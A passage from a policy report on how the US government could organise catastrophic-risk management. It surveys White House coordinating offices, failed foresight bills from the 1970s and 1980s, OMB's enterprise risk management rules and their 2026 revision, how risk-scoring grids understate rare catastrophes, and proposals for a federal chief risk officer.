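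Roberts also wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work but "may not foist those agencies upon the President," as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. This suggests putting an assessment office in the legislative branch, where the head of GAO serves a 15-year term and the president cannot simply dismiss him. The office could publish findings that embarrassed the White House, but it could not coordinate agencies or certify their budgets for the president, because the Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power.

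To make dismissals from an executive office more visible, Congress could still require the president to explain them. The law on inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside agencies, requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing one. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 of them without giving that notice. A reporting duty may embarrass a president, but it gives the official weak protection.

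### Which features lasted

| Post and year of law | How the president fills it | Longest known gap | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug policy director, 1988 | Senate confirmation | About two years without a confirmed director, 2017–19 | Sara Carter confirmed in January |
| Nonproliferation coordinator, 1996 | Designation | Unclear whether anyone ever held it | No known holder |
| WMD coordinator, 2007 | Senate confirmation | Apparently never filled as the law specifies | No known holder; law still in force |
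| National Cyber Director, 2021 | Senate confirmation | About ten months without a confirmed director, 2023 | Sean Cairncross, confirmed in 2025 |
| Pandemic office director, 2022 | Presidential appointment | More than 17 months, 2025–26 | Sara Brenner, on loan from the health department |

The text of a statute is its most durable part, because a president cannot repeal it and Congress rarely does. This has some value, since Trump could revive the pandemic office in 2026 without asking Congress, and future presidents could do the same for the WMD coordinator. Legal rank was less useful. The drug director belonged to the president's cabinet from 1993 to 2009, but later presidents left the director out, even though the statute gives the post the same rank as a department head.

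Routine work involving other agencies also continued. ONDCP's *FY 2026 Compliance Review Report* (2025) shows that in March 2025, with no confirmed director, the drug office was still grading agencies on how well their budget paperwork met its rules. Career staff could keep doing this work because the law set the yearly steps and agencies knew what to send. The strategies appeared less reliably, probably because they needed decisions from political leaders who had not yet arrived or did not agree.

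The drug office's grants gave it supporters outside Washington. In 2017 a leaked White House budget proposal would have cut the office's funding by about 95 percent, mostly by ending its two main grant programs. Police forces and community groups objected, members of both parties supported them, and Congress kept the funding. The pandemic office had no comparable group of grant recipients when it lost its staff in 2025.

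A catastrophic risk office would have few natural defenders of this kind. Congress could give it grants for states and cities to prepare for long power failures or food shortages, which would give mayors and governors a reason to protect it. But running a large grant program would take staff time and could draw the office into the operational work that made the 1958 emergency office too big for the White House.

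## Bills for a federal office to study long-range trends

A coordinator with budget powers would still need someone to work out which dangers deserved the money. Since the 1970s, members of Congress have introduced bills to require that kind of analysis under the name of foresight, the organized study of long-range trends and possible futures to inform present decisions. The bills mostly concerned population, natural resources and the economy. Some also proposed an office, which Congress never created, that would have done much of the warning and assessment work a catastrophic risk office would need.

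### The 1974 House rule

The House adopted committee reforms on October 8, 1974, that took effect the following January, according to the House's *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*. One new clause required committees to "undertake futures research and forecasting" on the subjects they handled. Lanouette quoted the clause in a 1978 National Journal article and found that it had already changed how some of Congress worked.

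The Congressional Research Service set up a Futures Research Group in 1975. By 1978 its five analysts were getting requests from more than half of all congressional offices. They helped committees plan hearings on the future of small business, aging and water supplies, and in 1977 they wrote the first "impact forecast" to appear in a committee's report on a bill. Members of Congress interested in the subject founded a Congressional Clearinghouse on the Future, which published a newsletter and held monthly dinners with speakers such as the anthropologist Margaret Mead. It had 66 representatives and four senators as members.

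The rule did not set a deadline, require a report or oblige a committee to act on a forecast. Representative Butler Derrick, a South Carolina Democrat, tried to strengthen it with H.R. 10421, the "sunrise" bill, which would have required a forecast in every bill that a committee sent to the House floor. Derrick's bill did not become law. Some committee chairmen wanted studies only on topics they considered important, or kept the results from their colleagues. Anne Cheatham, who ran the Clearinghouse, told Lanouette that executive branch officials feared Congress would order them to fix any problem they described honestly. The House rules still had a clause on forecasting in the 2020s, but it set no deadline.

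Elmer Staats, who led GAO from 1966 to 1981, supported a wider effort. A former member of his team told the National Academy of Public Administration that the team had tried to put foresight requirements into legislation wherever they could.

### The planning bill of 1975

Senators Hubert Humphrey (D-Minnesota) and Jacob Javits (R-New York) introduced the Balanced Growth and Economic Planning Act (S. 1795) on May 21, 1975, during a severe recession with high inflation. An identical House bill, H.R. 7678, followed on June 5. The most detailed contemporary analysis is Herbert Stein's *Economic Planning and the Improvement of Economic Policy* (1975). Stein, who had chaired President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers, opposed the bill.

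The bill would have created a three-member Economic Planning Board in the Executive Office of the President, with members confirmed by the Senate. One of its promoters expected about 500 employees and a budget of $50 million, which would have made the board about as large as OMB. Every two years, the board would have drafted a national plan with economic objectives, forecasts of production and investment by industry, and proposals for new laws. A council that included the whole cabinet would have revised the draft, and the president would then have sent it to Congress.

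The bill would have given every congressional committee 60 days to comment on the plan. After 105 days the Joint Economic Committee would have recommended approving or rejecting it, and Congress would have had another 15 days to vote. The president could not have carried out any part that Congress rejected. The board could have required an agency to explain in writing whether a proposed budget or regulation was consistent with the approved plan.

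The Joint Economic Committee discussed the idea at a hearing on June 12. When a witness complained that nobody had defined "planning," Humphrey replied that the hearings were meant to produce a clearer definition. Stein thought the vagueness helped the sponsors because specific targets for inflation or incomes would have lost votes. He also predicted that the bill would fail because it took power from the Treasury, OMB, the Federal Reserve and most congressional committees.

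The bill to create a planning board failed. In 1978 Congress passed a milder law, the Humphrey-Hawkins Act, which required short-term and medium-term economic goals but did not create a board. In *Foresight and National Decisions* (1988), Lindsey Grant, a former State Department official who favored better foresight, cited the years that followed as evidence that such a law achieves little when the president has other goals. His book is the fullest account of the attempts to legislate foresight in the 1970s and 1980s.

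### Global 2000 and its follow-up

In May 1977 President Carter asked the State Department and the Council on Environmental Quality, a small White House office, to project changes in the world's population, resources and environment to the end of the century. Their *Global 2000 Report to the President* appeared in 1980 and received front-page coverage. It projected a more crowded and polluted world if policies did not change. Under that assumption, the population would reach about 6.35 billion by 2000 and food prices would roughly double after adjusting for inflation. The population figure was slightly too high, but real food prices fell.

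The study's findings about the government have held up better. Staff found that agencies used inconsistent methods and assumptions, so one department's population forecast might not match the one another used to estimate food supplies. Someone who had read a draft told Lanouette that federal forecasts were reliable for domestic, short-term questions within one department, and much less reliable for anything international, long-term or shared between departments. Most global catastrophic risks have all three of these features.

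In January 1981, in the last days of Carter's term, the follow-up report *Global Future: Time to Act* proposed a coordinating unit, preferably in the Executive Office, with about 20 staff and $6 million a year. The unit would evaluate long-term trends in population, resources and the environment, coordinate federal programs in those fields and recommend action to the president. A center within it would make sure the government had adequate data and computer models. A separate institute, partly public and partly private, would bring in outside analysts.

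The Reagan administration did not create the unit. Instead, Alan Hill, the new chairman of the Council on Environmental Quality, led a Global Issues Work Group of officials from the main departments. At its first meeting, in January 1982, the group considered a broad agenda that included better data and forecasts and advice on long-term policy. It drafted environmental principles for a United Nations meeting but met only twice in 1984. Reagan abolished the cabinet council above it in April 1985.

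### How the critical trends office would have worked

Representatives Al Gore, a Tennessee Democrat, and Newt Gingrich, a Georgia Republican, introduced the first Critical Trends Assessment bill, H.R. 3070, in 1983. It would have created an Office of Critical Trends Analysis in the Executive Office, with $5 million a year. Simon (1984), in *Global Foresight Bills*, quoted much of the text in order to attack it, and Grant described the rest. Together they show how the office would have operated:

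1. The staff would analyze information that the government already held. The bill assumed that agencies had plenty of data and lacked a systematic way of using it, so the office would not run its own surveys or monitoring.
2. They would identify critical trends and "alternative futures" for the next 20 years. They would also study the economic, technological, political, environmental, demographic and social causes and consequences.
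3. They would examine how existing policies, and possible replacements, might change those trends.
4. Departments responsible for a policy would have a chance to comment. The office would have to consider their comments and include them in its reports to the president.
5. Every four years the office would publish a report explaining its conclusions and the information behind them.
6. Congress would respond with reports of its own every two years. A commission of public officials and private citizens would advise the office.

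The office would also review federal laws, regulations and programs for their long-term effects and prepare reports for the president between the editions due every four years. Grant considered this the bill's "sleeper" provision, because a director the president listened to could have used it to question almost any policy. But the bill did not entitle the office to see proposals before the president decided on them. Grant expected White House staff to treat the office as an irritating critic of decisions they had already made, and to ignore it.

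Only Congress was therefore required to respond. Departments could comment, and the president could reject or ignore a finding. The office could not have reviewed agencies' budget requests or ordered anyone to prepare a plan. It also lacked the authority to reconcile agencies' statistics, although the Global 2000 study had identified that as the main weakness. An analyst who found two incompatible population forecasts could have pointed out the conflict but not made either agency change its method.

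### What happened to the bills

The bill died in the House Government Operations Committee, whose chairman, Jack Brooks of Texas, showed little interest in it. Grant thought it might have done better in the Energy and Commerce Committee, which had held a workshop on foresight in May 1982 and whose staff had helped develop the legislation. Gore moved to the Senate and introduced the bill there as S. 1031 on April 30, 1985, according to the Congressional Record's *GORE, ALBERT, JR. (a Senator from Tennessee)*. The Congressional Record's *GINGRICH, NEWT (a Representative from Georgia)* dates the House version, H.R. 2690, to June 6.

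In April 1985 two Senate panels held a joint session on the government's ability to foresee problems. Gore then invited advocates of foresight to discuss how to build support for his bill, but got little help. According to Grant, an aide in Gingrich's office did not know that Gingrich had reintroduced it. Gore tried again in 1989, still asking for $5 million a year and a report every four years. That bill did not become law either, and the office was not created after he became vice president in 1993.

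Several related bills also failed in these years. The most ambitious was a 1983 bill from Senator Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, and Representative Richard Ottinger, a New York Democrat. It had 50 cosponsors and would have made a stable population a national goal and required all federal policies to be interpreted "in accordance with" it. A cabinet-level council would have produced the projections. At the bill's only hearing, in July 1984, Russell Peterson of the National Audubon Society, a former chairman of the Council on Environmental Quality, doubted that such a council could work. He proposed a small coordinating office in the Executive Office and a GAO study of the government's existing forecasting. The 1987 version dropped the cabinet-level council and called for a report from the Council on Environmental Quality every three years.

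| Bill | Location | Duties and reports | Hearings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humphrey-Javits, 1975 (S. 1795, H.R. 7678) | Board in the Executive Office | National economic plan every two years | Joint Economic Committee, June 1975 | Not enacted |
| Hatfield-Ottinger, 1983 (S. 1025, H.R. 2491) | Cabinet-level council | Population policy, with periodic reports on trends | House subcommittee, July 1984 | Weaker version in 1987 (S. 1171, H.R. 2212), not enacted |
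| Gore-Gingrich, 1983 (H.R. 3070) and 1985 (S. 1031, H.R. 2690) | Office in the Executive Office | Trends report every four years and reviews of policy | None known on the bill itself | Died in committee; Gore tried again in 1989 |
| Wirth, 1983 (H.R. 3443) | Economic cooperation council with $20 million a year | Annual report on the economy | None known | Died in committee |
| Scheuer, 1984 (H.R. 5958) | Environmental Protection Agency | Annual report on environmental monitoring | None known | Not enacted |

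Representative Nicholas Mavroules of Massachusetts also sponsored H.J. Res. 248, a resolution asking the executive branch to improve its projections. The resolution, which would not have created an office or required a report, did not pass.

The group Zero Population Growth was committed to the Hatfield bill, and its lobbying helped keep the bill alive after most of the others had lapsed. Gore and Gingrich deliberately limited their bill to procedure and took no position on population or the environment. That made it less controversial, but also meant few voters cared whether it passed.

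### Objections and replies

The strongest opposition came from people who thought foresight was another name for government planning. Julian Simon, an economist writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, argued that an office set up to inform decisions would gradually start to direct businesses and families. Supporters did avoid the word "planning." Peterson had told a House subcommittee that it sounded like Soviet five-year plans to some people, so supporters spoke of "foresight capability" instead. He complained that Americans admired long-range planning in a company but distrusted it in a government. Simon replied that a company plans for itself and loses its own money if it is wrong, while a government plans for other people.

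Elliot Richardson, a Republican who had held four cabinet posts, answered the planning objection in his foreword to Grant's book. He argued that better forecasts would also help private companies plan, and that badly designed rules with unforeseen side effects tended to lead to more rules. The text of the Gore-Gingrich bill supports him, because the office could not have given businesses orders. Simon's fear was more reasonable for the Hatfield bill, which set a national goal and required agencies to follow it.

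Simon also distrusted official forecasts. Federal experts had predicted timber shortages in the late 1970s, but by 1983 prices had fallen to a quarter of their peak. The Department of Energy had expected oil prices to keep rising after 1979, and airlines and aircraft makers that relied on its forecasts suffered. Simon cited a study by the political scientist William Ascher that found government forecasters were no more accurate than others. Simon added that officials edit out disagreement as a report moves up the chain of command, and quoted the director of Global 2000 as saying he had been unable to correct a key statement he considered wrong.

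Some of this criticism is convincing, especially the point about editing. But Ascher's finding gives no reason to think that government forecasters were worse than private ones, and many oil companies and banks also expected expensive oil. Simon proposed paying universities and professional bodies for separate studies instead, which he guessed could cover all the office's topics for about $100,000 in total, though he gave no basis for that figure. His preference for markets also applies less well to catastrophes than to tin or timber. A company that expects a tin shortage can profit by opening a mine, but no company could earn enough from preventing a nuclear war to justify the cost.

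The 1989 Christian Science Monitor column *Let's Avoid an 'Official' Version of the Future* also objected that a central office would make it harder to justify the dozens of small federal teams that studied particular trends, so the government might end up with less good analysis. It warned that people would treat the office's report as the official version of the future, and that officials would be tempted to predict whatever suited existing policy. Simon thought $5 million was far too much, but the columnist thought it was far too little to study everything that might happen.

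The bill partly addressed the worry about a single official view of the future. It called for several alternative futures, required the office to include departments' comments in its reports to the president, and gave Congress a separate response. Gore (1985) argued for the office in *Government foresight* on the grounds that Washington lived with crisis management and growing debt because it did not look ahead. His argument explains why he wanted forecasts, but not how a small office would protect them from political pressure.

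Presidents also had reasons to be wary. Grant warned that no administration welcomes criticism of a decision it has already made, and that such criticism creates "an interest in getting rid of the offending voice." He noted that in 1972 the Nixon administration had played down unwelcome findings from a commission on population growth. An office inside the White House would have been especially vulnerable, because its warnings would have appeared under the president's name.

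### Foresight bills since the 1990s

After 1989, the main fight over foresight was about an office Congress already had, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a 1972 law created OTA to give Congress early indications of the good and bad effects of new technology. It produced about 750 reports and other publications in more than two decades. Congress stopped funding it in 1995, the year Gingrich became Speaker of the House. He had sponsored a bill for an office to study trends for the president, but as Speaker he wanted a smaller congressional staff and thought members could consult scientists directly.

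Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so reviving the office mainly requires money. In September 2019, Representatives Mark Takano (D-CA) and Bill Foster (D-IL) and Senators Mazie Hirono (D-HI) and Thom Tillis (R-NC) introduced a bill to revive it. The bill included changes meant to make OTA more accessible and responsive to members, according to Martin (2019), in *New Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Revive, Improve Office of Technology Assessment*. It did not pass. On May 2, 2025, 34 House Democrats backed a letter asking for $6 million for OTA in the next budget. Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) reported that Takano's office planned another bill but had not given a date.

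A revived OTA would help Congress understand dangerous technologies, but it would not coordinate departments or have special responsibility for volcanoes, asteroids or nuclear war. The 2022 Act came closer to the old foresight bills by ordering 30-year risk estimates, though it assigned them to DHS and required them only once a decade. Clarke and Eddy's proposed National Warning Office would have resembled Gore's office more closely, but it appeared in a 2017 book, not a bill.

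### What exists without a foresight law

The National Intelligence Council published the best-known American foresight reports, the *Global Trends* series, which began in 1997. Editions usually appeared at the start of a presidential term, and each looked about two decades ahead. Analysts consulted academics, businesses and officials in other countries, and described several possible futures instead of one prediction.

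The series has apparently stopped. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced the closure of the Strategic Futures Group, the team that wrote the reports. Her office accused the team of pursuing a partisan agenda and said its draft of the 2025 edition broke professional standards and conflicted with the president's priorities. Outsiders cannot check the accusation without seeing the draft. The latest known edition was published in 2021, and no law requires a future director to produce another.

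Foresight work has been more secure at GAO. The agency opened a Center for Strategic Foresight in 2018 and expanded its technology assessment work the following year, taking over some of OTA's former work. It also publishes studies of long-term trends that might affect government. Because GAO works for Congress, a president who dislikes a report cannot close the team that wrote it. For the same reason, its analysts do not attend the meetings where the White House decides policy, and agencies do not have to follow their recommendations.

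### Whether a trends office would have changed decisions

Similar bodies had little influence when they only published reports. Nixon set up a National Goals Research Staff in 1969 to report every July 4, but Stein wrote that it issued only one report because that report was so remote from anyone's interests. In the 1970s the Labor Department regularly published detailed long-range forecasts for each industry, and Stein found no sign that they affected the economy.

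The January 2017 edition of *Global Trends* included a scenario in which a pandemic in 2023 sharply reduced international travel. The White House disbanded its pandemic directorate in 2018, and COVID-19 emerged in 2019. The scenario was an illustration, not a forecast, but the government's own analysts had presented it to an incoming administration, and no one had to explain what they would do about it.

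Better forecasts would not have solved every problem. Stein recalled that a large, competent federal energy study in 1970 considered whether oil producers might form an effective cartel and judged it unlikely. Three years later the producers cut supplies and prices soared. Even after the danger was obvious, the government took years to agree on a policy, mainly because the public wanted cheap energy.

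Analysis had more effect when it was part of a decision. Grant compared two tools created by the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969: the Council on Environmental Quality's respected annual report, and the environmental impact statement that agencies had to write before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. Grant thought the statements had obviously done more to make officials consider the environment, partly because opponents could sue over a poor one. But agencies wrote only 549 statements in 1985, down from about 2,000 in 1973, and the statements worked better for analyzing a highway than a national energy policy.

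The National Indicators System, a short-lived project of the Reagan White House, also suggests that access matters. In 1981 its staff began briefing the president and senior officials directly on social and economic trends, and a later review found that the briefings appeared to influence several decisions. By spring 1982 the project had nearly ended. Its organizers had trouble getting time on the president's calendar and could not keep up with the White House's changing needs.

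Grant therefore proposed an "ombudsman" instead of a trends office. With a few staff, this official would review every decision paper headed for the NSC or the cabinet, check it for overlooked side effects, and send it to the right expert in another agency with a short deadline for comment. For example, if the Energy Department wanted to subsidize fuel made from crops, a water specialist at the Environmental Protection Agency would hear about it before the president decided. The ombudsman would not need control over budgets but would need the president's trust, so the post would face the same risk of neglect as any other in the White House.

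On this evidence, the critical trends office would probably have changed few decisions. It might have given Congress and the public a useful record of neglected dangers, and a determined president could have made good use of it. Budget authority would have helped in some cases, but a right to comment before a decision might have mattered as much and would have threatened fewer departments. Grant's method is particularly weak when applied to catastrophic risk because it starts with proposals that agencies are already making. An ombudsman could have objected to a plan to cut a respirator stockpile, but would have received no paper about a danger that no agency had thought to address.

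## Risk management inside agencies and the idea of a federal chief risk officer

Federal agencies already use enterprise risk management (ERM) to spot dangers before anyone proposes a policy about them. ERM is the practice of listing, ranking and managing all the risks to an organization's goals together. Some agencies also have a chief risk officer, who is responsible for the agency's overall view of its risks, and a few people have proposed appointing one for the entire federal government.

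Agency staff started the spread of enterprise risk management (ERM) through the federal government. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2016) traces it to 2008, when staff from the Education, Commerce and Treasury departments and other agencies formed an informal group to share methods. In July 2016, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) made ERM mandatory by rewriting Circular A-123, its guidance on how agencies prevent errors, waste and fraud.

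### How an agency builds a risk profile

OMB's *Management's Responsibility for Enterprise Risk Management and Internal Control* (2016) required every executive agency to keep a risk profile, a ranked list of the most serious risks to its objectives. The first profiles were due in June 2017. To produce one, an agency would:

1. Name its objectives, which cover its mission, its daily operations, the reliability of its reports and its compliance with the law.
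2. List what could prevent it from meeting them, and select the most significant risks.
3. Rate the impact and likelihood of each risk as high, medium or low, assuming that it took no special precautions.
4. Record its current response, which could be to accept the risk, avoid it, reduce it or share it with someone else, and then rate the risk that remained.
5. Compare the remaining risk with its "risk appetite," the broad amount of risk its leaders will accept, and its "risk tolerance," the shortfall it can accept on a particular objective.
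6. Propose further action, name an owner, and choose an existing process, such as the annual budget, for carrying the action out.
7. Review the profile at least once a year and discuss the main findings with OMB.

In OMB's illustration, an agency might miss its program targets because its outside partners lack capacity. The agency rates both the impact and the likelihood of this risk as high, but the technical help it already gives the partners lowers the likelihood to medium. It decides to check their capacity through quarterly reports and makes the program office responsible.

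OMB expected risk profiles to contain sensitive material, such as frank descriptions of an agency's weaknesses and early budget ideas, so agencies could keep the profiles private. This privacy probably made managers more honest, but it also means outsiders cannot easily check whether any agency lists a global catastrophe.

### The 2026 revision

The requirement lasted less than ten years. On March 10, 2026, OMB replaced the circular, dropped "Enterprise Risk Management" from the title and returned the focus to fraud, waste and improper payments. OMB's *Management's Responsibility for Internal Control* (2026) still requires agencies to do yearly evaluations of their internal controls, the checks that keep money and operations in order. Risk profiles, risk councils and ERM now appear only among "best practices." The new circular does not mention chief risk officers, which the 2016 version had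 described as an option.

The new circular keeps a simpler five-step risk assessment. An agency sets its objectives and tolerances, identifies risks, rates them on a grid of likelihood and impact, responds, and monitors the results. OMB tells agencies to consider types of risk that include fraud, data security, privacy, contracts and grants. The circular mentions natural disasters mainly as an example of something beyond an agency's control.

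In *Adapting with agility to OMB's revised A-123 guidelines*, the consulting firm Guidehouse reads the change as leaving risk management to each agency's leaders, and advises them not to overhaul their existing programs. Enterprise risk management (ERM) continues in government. AGA's *2026 ERM Workshop Executive Summary* (2026) describes government risk managers discussing AI governance, cybersecurity and improper payments. But agency heads can now drop most ERM work if they choose.

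### Why a scoring grid can hide a catastrophe

Many organizations score risks on a five-by-five grid, rating likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two for a maximum score of 25. Suppose an agency's grid rates an event's likelihood as 1 if its yearly chance is below 10 percent and 5 if it is above 80 percent. An impact of 1 means a loss below $1 million, and the cutoff rises tenfold with each level, so 5 covers every loss above $1 billion.

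In this example, the agency has an old payment system with a 90 percent chance each year of causing $50 million in errors and delays. It also considers a supervolcanic eruption large enough to end civilization. Ord's *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach* (2021) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from such an eruption at roughly 1 in 10,000 per century, or about one in a million per year. The agency values the loss at $600 trillion, Posner's minimum figure for human extinction. All numbers except Ord's and Posner's estimates are invented.

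| | Old payment system | Supervolcanic eruption |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 90 percent | 1 in 1 million |
| Likelihood score | 5 | 1 |
| Loss if it happens | $50 million | $600 trillion |
| Impact score | 3 | 5 |
| Score on the grid | 15 | 5 |
| Expected loss per year | $45 million | $600 million |

On the grid, the payment system risk scores three times as high as an eruption that would end civilization. But measured by expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss, the eruption is about 13 times as serious.

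The grid fails because its top and bottom categories are too wide. It gives the same impact score to a $2 billion flood and to a loss 300,000 times larger. An event in the lowest likelihood category can never score more than 5, however severe it is. A 40 percent chance of losing $5 million, which is an expected loss of only $2 million, would score 3 for likelihood and 2 for impact on most versions of this grid. Its overall score of 6 would rank it above the eruption.

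An agency could keep a grid and avoid most of this problem. It would need scales long enough to include very rare and very large events, with each step on both scales representing a factor of ten, and it would have to add the two scores instead of multiplying them. The ranking would then roughly follow expected loss. Managers can also overrule a score, and some grids automatically flag any risk with the highest impact.

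Expected loss has its own weakness, because it depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If Ord's estimate is ten times too high, the eruption's expected loss is $60 million, still more than the payment system's. If it is a hundred times too high, the expected loss is $6 million and the payment system ranks first. The two expected losses are equal if the yearly chance of an eruption is about 1 in 13 million.

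An agency also cannot decide what to buy from the size of an expected loss alone. Suppose a new payment system would cost $20 million a year and prevent $36 million in losses. For the same price, the agency could support research on growing food without much sunlight, which might help people survive after an eruption. The payment system would be the better purchase if the research reduced the expected loss from the eruption by 1 percent, or $6 million a year, but not if it reduced the loss by 10 percent, or $60 million. The useful comparison is how much each dollar reduces the risk, which neither the grid nor a simple list of expected losses shows.

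The sample scales in the 2016 circular were even less suited to catastrophes. They had only three levels, and a "medium" likelihood meant an event was more likely than not, so a 40 percent chance of nuclear war would count as low. Impact depended on whether the agency could still meet its objectives, so a missed program target and the collapse of civilization could both count as high. OMB let agencies design their own scales, but it required formal internal controls only for risks with at least medium impact and medium likelihood. That threshold suited frequent problems such as accounting errors, but it gave managers little reason to spend time on rare disasters.

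### Chief risk officers in the agencies

The government does not appear to publish a count of its chief risk officers, and OMB never required agencies to appoint one. Shortly before the 2016 circular came out, an official told Federal News Network that each agency would decide for itself who should lead ERM. The Census Bureau and the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service were among those that had already created the post. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has had a chief risk officer since at least 2014.

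The best available figures come from Guidehouse's *Government Enterprise Risk Management 2024 Survey Results* (2024), which the firm produced with the Association for Federal Enterprise Risk Management. The people who answered worked in 48 federal organizations, including all 15 cabinet departments, but Guidehouse did not publish how many people took part. They were volunteers reached through the association's mailing list and social media, and about two-thirds worked in risk management. The percentages therefore describe a group of interested employees, not a representative sample of agencies:

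- 85 percent said their organization had a formal ERM program;
- 73 percent said a chief risk officer led the program;
- 81 percent said ten or fewer people worked on it, including contractors, and about half said five or fewer;
- 63 percent put its yearly budget below $1 million;
- 44 percent said its leader reported to the head of the organization or the deputy, while 21 percent named the chief financial officer and 16 percent the chief operating officer.

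Some leaders of enterprise risk management (ERM) programs also have other jobs. Only 38 percent of respondents said the leader spent more than three-quarters of his or her time on ERM. Based on these figures, a typical chief risk officer has a few staff, fairly good access to senior leaders and little money.

ERM has less influence over spending. Only 19 percent of respondents considered it highly or very highly integrated with their agency's budget process, while half said it was integrated slightly or not at all. Asked to choose up to three changes that would most help their organization deal with risk, respondents most often picked a clearer link between risk and resource decisions. Two-thirds said ERM had improved management decisions, but only 26 percent said it had prevented a significant negative event. Most respondents run the programs themselves, so they are more likely to overstate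 the benefits than to understate them.

The title of chief risk officer does not seem to guarantee influence. Respondents rated the effectiveness of programs led by chief risk officers at 3.61 on a five-point scale, against 3.06 for other programs. But organizations with a chief risk officer scored slightly lower than others on how well they considered risk in all critical decisions, 3.16 against 3.35. The gap on that question was larger between organizations where the program leader reported directly to the agency head or board, which scored 3.92, and the rest, which scored 3.02. The survey cannot show that the reporting line caused this, because an agency head who already cares about risk may choose to supervise the program personally.

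Risk managers mostly worry about management problems. When asked which emerging risks their agency should add to its risk profile, 39 percent chose employee retention and 15 percent chose infectious diseases. Some agencies probably already had disease on their profiles after COVID-19. But Guidehouse (2020) found that during the pandemic, only half of that year's respondents said their ERM program was highly or extremely engaged in their organization's response.

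In 2019, GAO audited 23 agencies and found gaps in how they managed even a familiar danger, cybersecurity risk. *US federal agencies have poor cyber risk management* (Bushell-Embling, 2019) reports that 16 had not fully established a strategy for these risks, and 13 had no complete process for coordinating their cybersecurity and ERM programs. GAO noted that OMB and DHS had begun to address four of the problems agencies reported, but not the problem of bringing cyber risks into ERM.

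A more recent GAO audit looked at strategic reviews, the yearly meetings where agencies were supposed to discuss their risk profiles under the 2016 circular. None of the four agencies GAO selected had fully carried out OMB's new requirements for these reviews. The State Department and the General Services Administration had written no procedures for them, and State would not confirm that it planned to hold one.

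The 2026 revision may weaken these programs further. In the 2024 survey, 49 percent of respondents said their agency had set up ERM mainly because OMB required it, while 29 percent cited a desire for better decisions.

### Risks that no agency owns

Better scores and stronger chief risk officers would still leave a gap, because each agency manages only the risks to its own mission. In Federal News Network's *OMB's A-123 rewrite to flip risk management on its head* (2015), OMB official Mike Wetklow said of the coming rules that OMB wanted agencies to think more broadly about any challenge to their missions. This focus on mission is reasonable for running an agency, but a danger to the whole country can be a side issue for every agency it affects.

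Suppose federal agencies were planning for an attack or a solar storm that cut electric power across much of the United States for three months. The Treasury would list the outage as a threat to federal payments, the health department as a threat to hospitals, and the Agriculture Department as a threat to food aid. Each would choose a sensible response, such as buying generators and signing a fuel contract. But all three might rely on the same fuel suppliers, who could not serve everyone at once. Each agency's risk profile would show a reduced risk, and no one would be responsible for noticing that the plans conflicted.

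These profiles would also leave no agency responsible for prevention. The Treasury cannot strengthen the power grid, so it can only accept the risk or prepare for the consequences. The 2016 circular encouraged this by treating natural disasters as risks that an agency often has to accept and cover with a contingency plan. The Energy Department is better placed to act, but it has no reason to count losses to the Treasury and the hospitals in its own profile, so it may spend too little on prevention even if it scores its own risks perfectly.

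Combining all the agencies' profiles would reveal some of these overlaps but would not produce a reliable ranking, because agencies define "high" impact by their own objectives and use different scales. A national risk assessment, like the one the 2022 Act requires, instead starts from harm to the country as a whole.

### A chief risk officer for the whole government

In July 2020 a group of former senior officials recommended that OMB appoint an enterprise risk officer, in a report published by the American Council for Technology and Industry Advisory Council. According to i360Gov's summary of the report, the officer would lead efforts to quantify threats to data, information technology and intellectual property. The proposal was about cyberattacks and covered private industry as well as government.

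The title became more popular in 2021, when Ord promoted a chief risk officer for Britain and Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* brought the idea to American readers. That July, Tom Brandt, the chief risk officer of the IRS, made a broader proposal for the United States in the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Getting to Ten Will Require More Government-wide Support and Action* (2021). Brandt wrote that some agencies had built good ERM programs in the five years since the 2016 circular, but progress was "very uneven" and some promising programs had faded after a change of leadership.

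Brandt proposed a federal chief risk officer in OMB who would set minimum standards for ERM, leave agencies to decide how to meet them, and help agencies work together on shared risks. OMB's budget examiners, who review agencies' spending requests, would ask to see risk profiles. Congressional committees would then ask in budget hearings whether the money matched the most serious risks. Brandt's examples of shared risks included the failure of the energy grid and contaminated food or water, but the proposal was not specifically about global catastrophes.

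Brandt also suggested that each administration compile its own list of top risks from the agencies' profiles. GAO has published a High Risk List every two years for decades, and many of the same problems have stayed on it throughout. Agencies may feel less responsible for a list that comes from Congress's auditors. Brandt acknowledged that OMB had once tried such a list "without much success," and warned against producing another list without acting on it.

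OMB is the obvious place for the officer because it reviews nearly every agency's budget and works directly for the president. Unlike the drug policy director, who has to persuade OMB from outside, a chief risk officer there could raise a neglected danger while examiners were still deciding what to recommend. In the power failure example, the officer could point out that three departments were counting on the same fuel and ask OMB's director to choose one of them to fix the problem. The officer would need little staff because the agencies would do most of the analysis.

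Placing the officer in OMB also has disadvantages. OMB's leaders are usually trying to hold down spending, and a chief risk officer would be asking for money to prevent events that may never happen. The OMB director could overrule the officer in private, so Congress might never learn of the disagreement. Drug budget certification at least puts the disagreement in writing. OMB's priorities can also change quickly, as its retreat from ERM in 2026 shows. An official there would be less involved than the NSC staff in intelligence and crisis decisions, and so poorly placed to warn the president of a growing danger.

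Brandt expected resistance from agencies that had made little progress or feared what would happen if they shared their risks more openly. That fear is reasonable, because an agency that admits to a serious weakness may face a hostile hearing and get no money to fix it. Brandt thought that placing the officer in OMB would ease the fear if OMB also considered risk in its budget decisions. Placing the officer there could instead heighten the fear if agencies came to believe that OMB might use their risk profiles to justify cutting their programs.

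Another objection is that a risk officer can make other managers feel less responsible. David Mader, the OMB official who led the 2016 revision, told Federal News Network that the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton had no risk officer when he was an executive there. The partners who ran its business units had to certify every month that they had identified and dealt with their own risks. This is a good argument against a chief risk officer who takes over program managers' work. It is less convincing for a national catastrophe, because a dozen agencies could each honestly certify their own part without anyone checking the overall risk.

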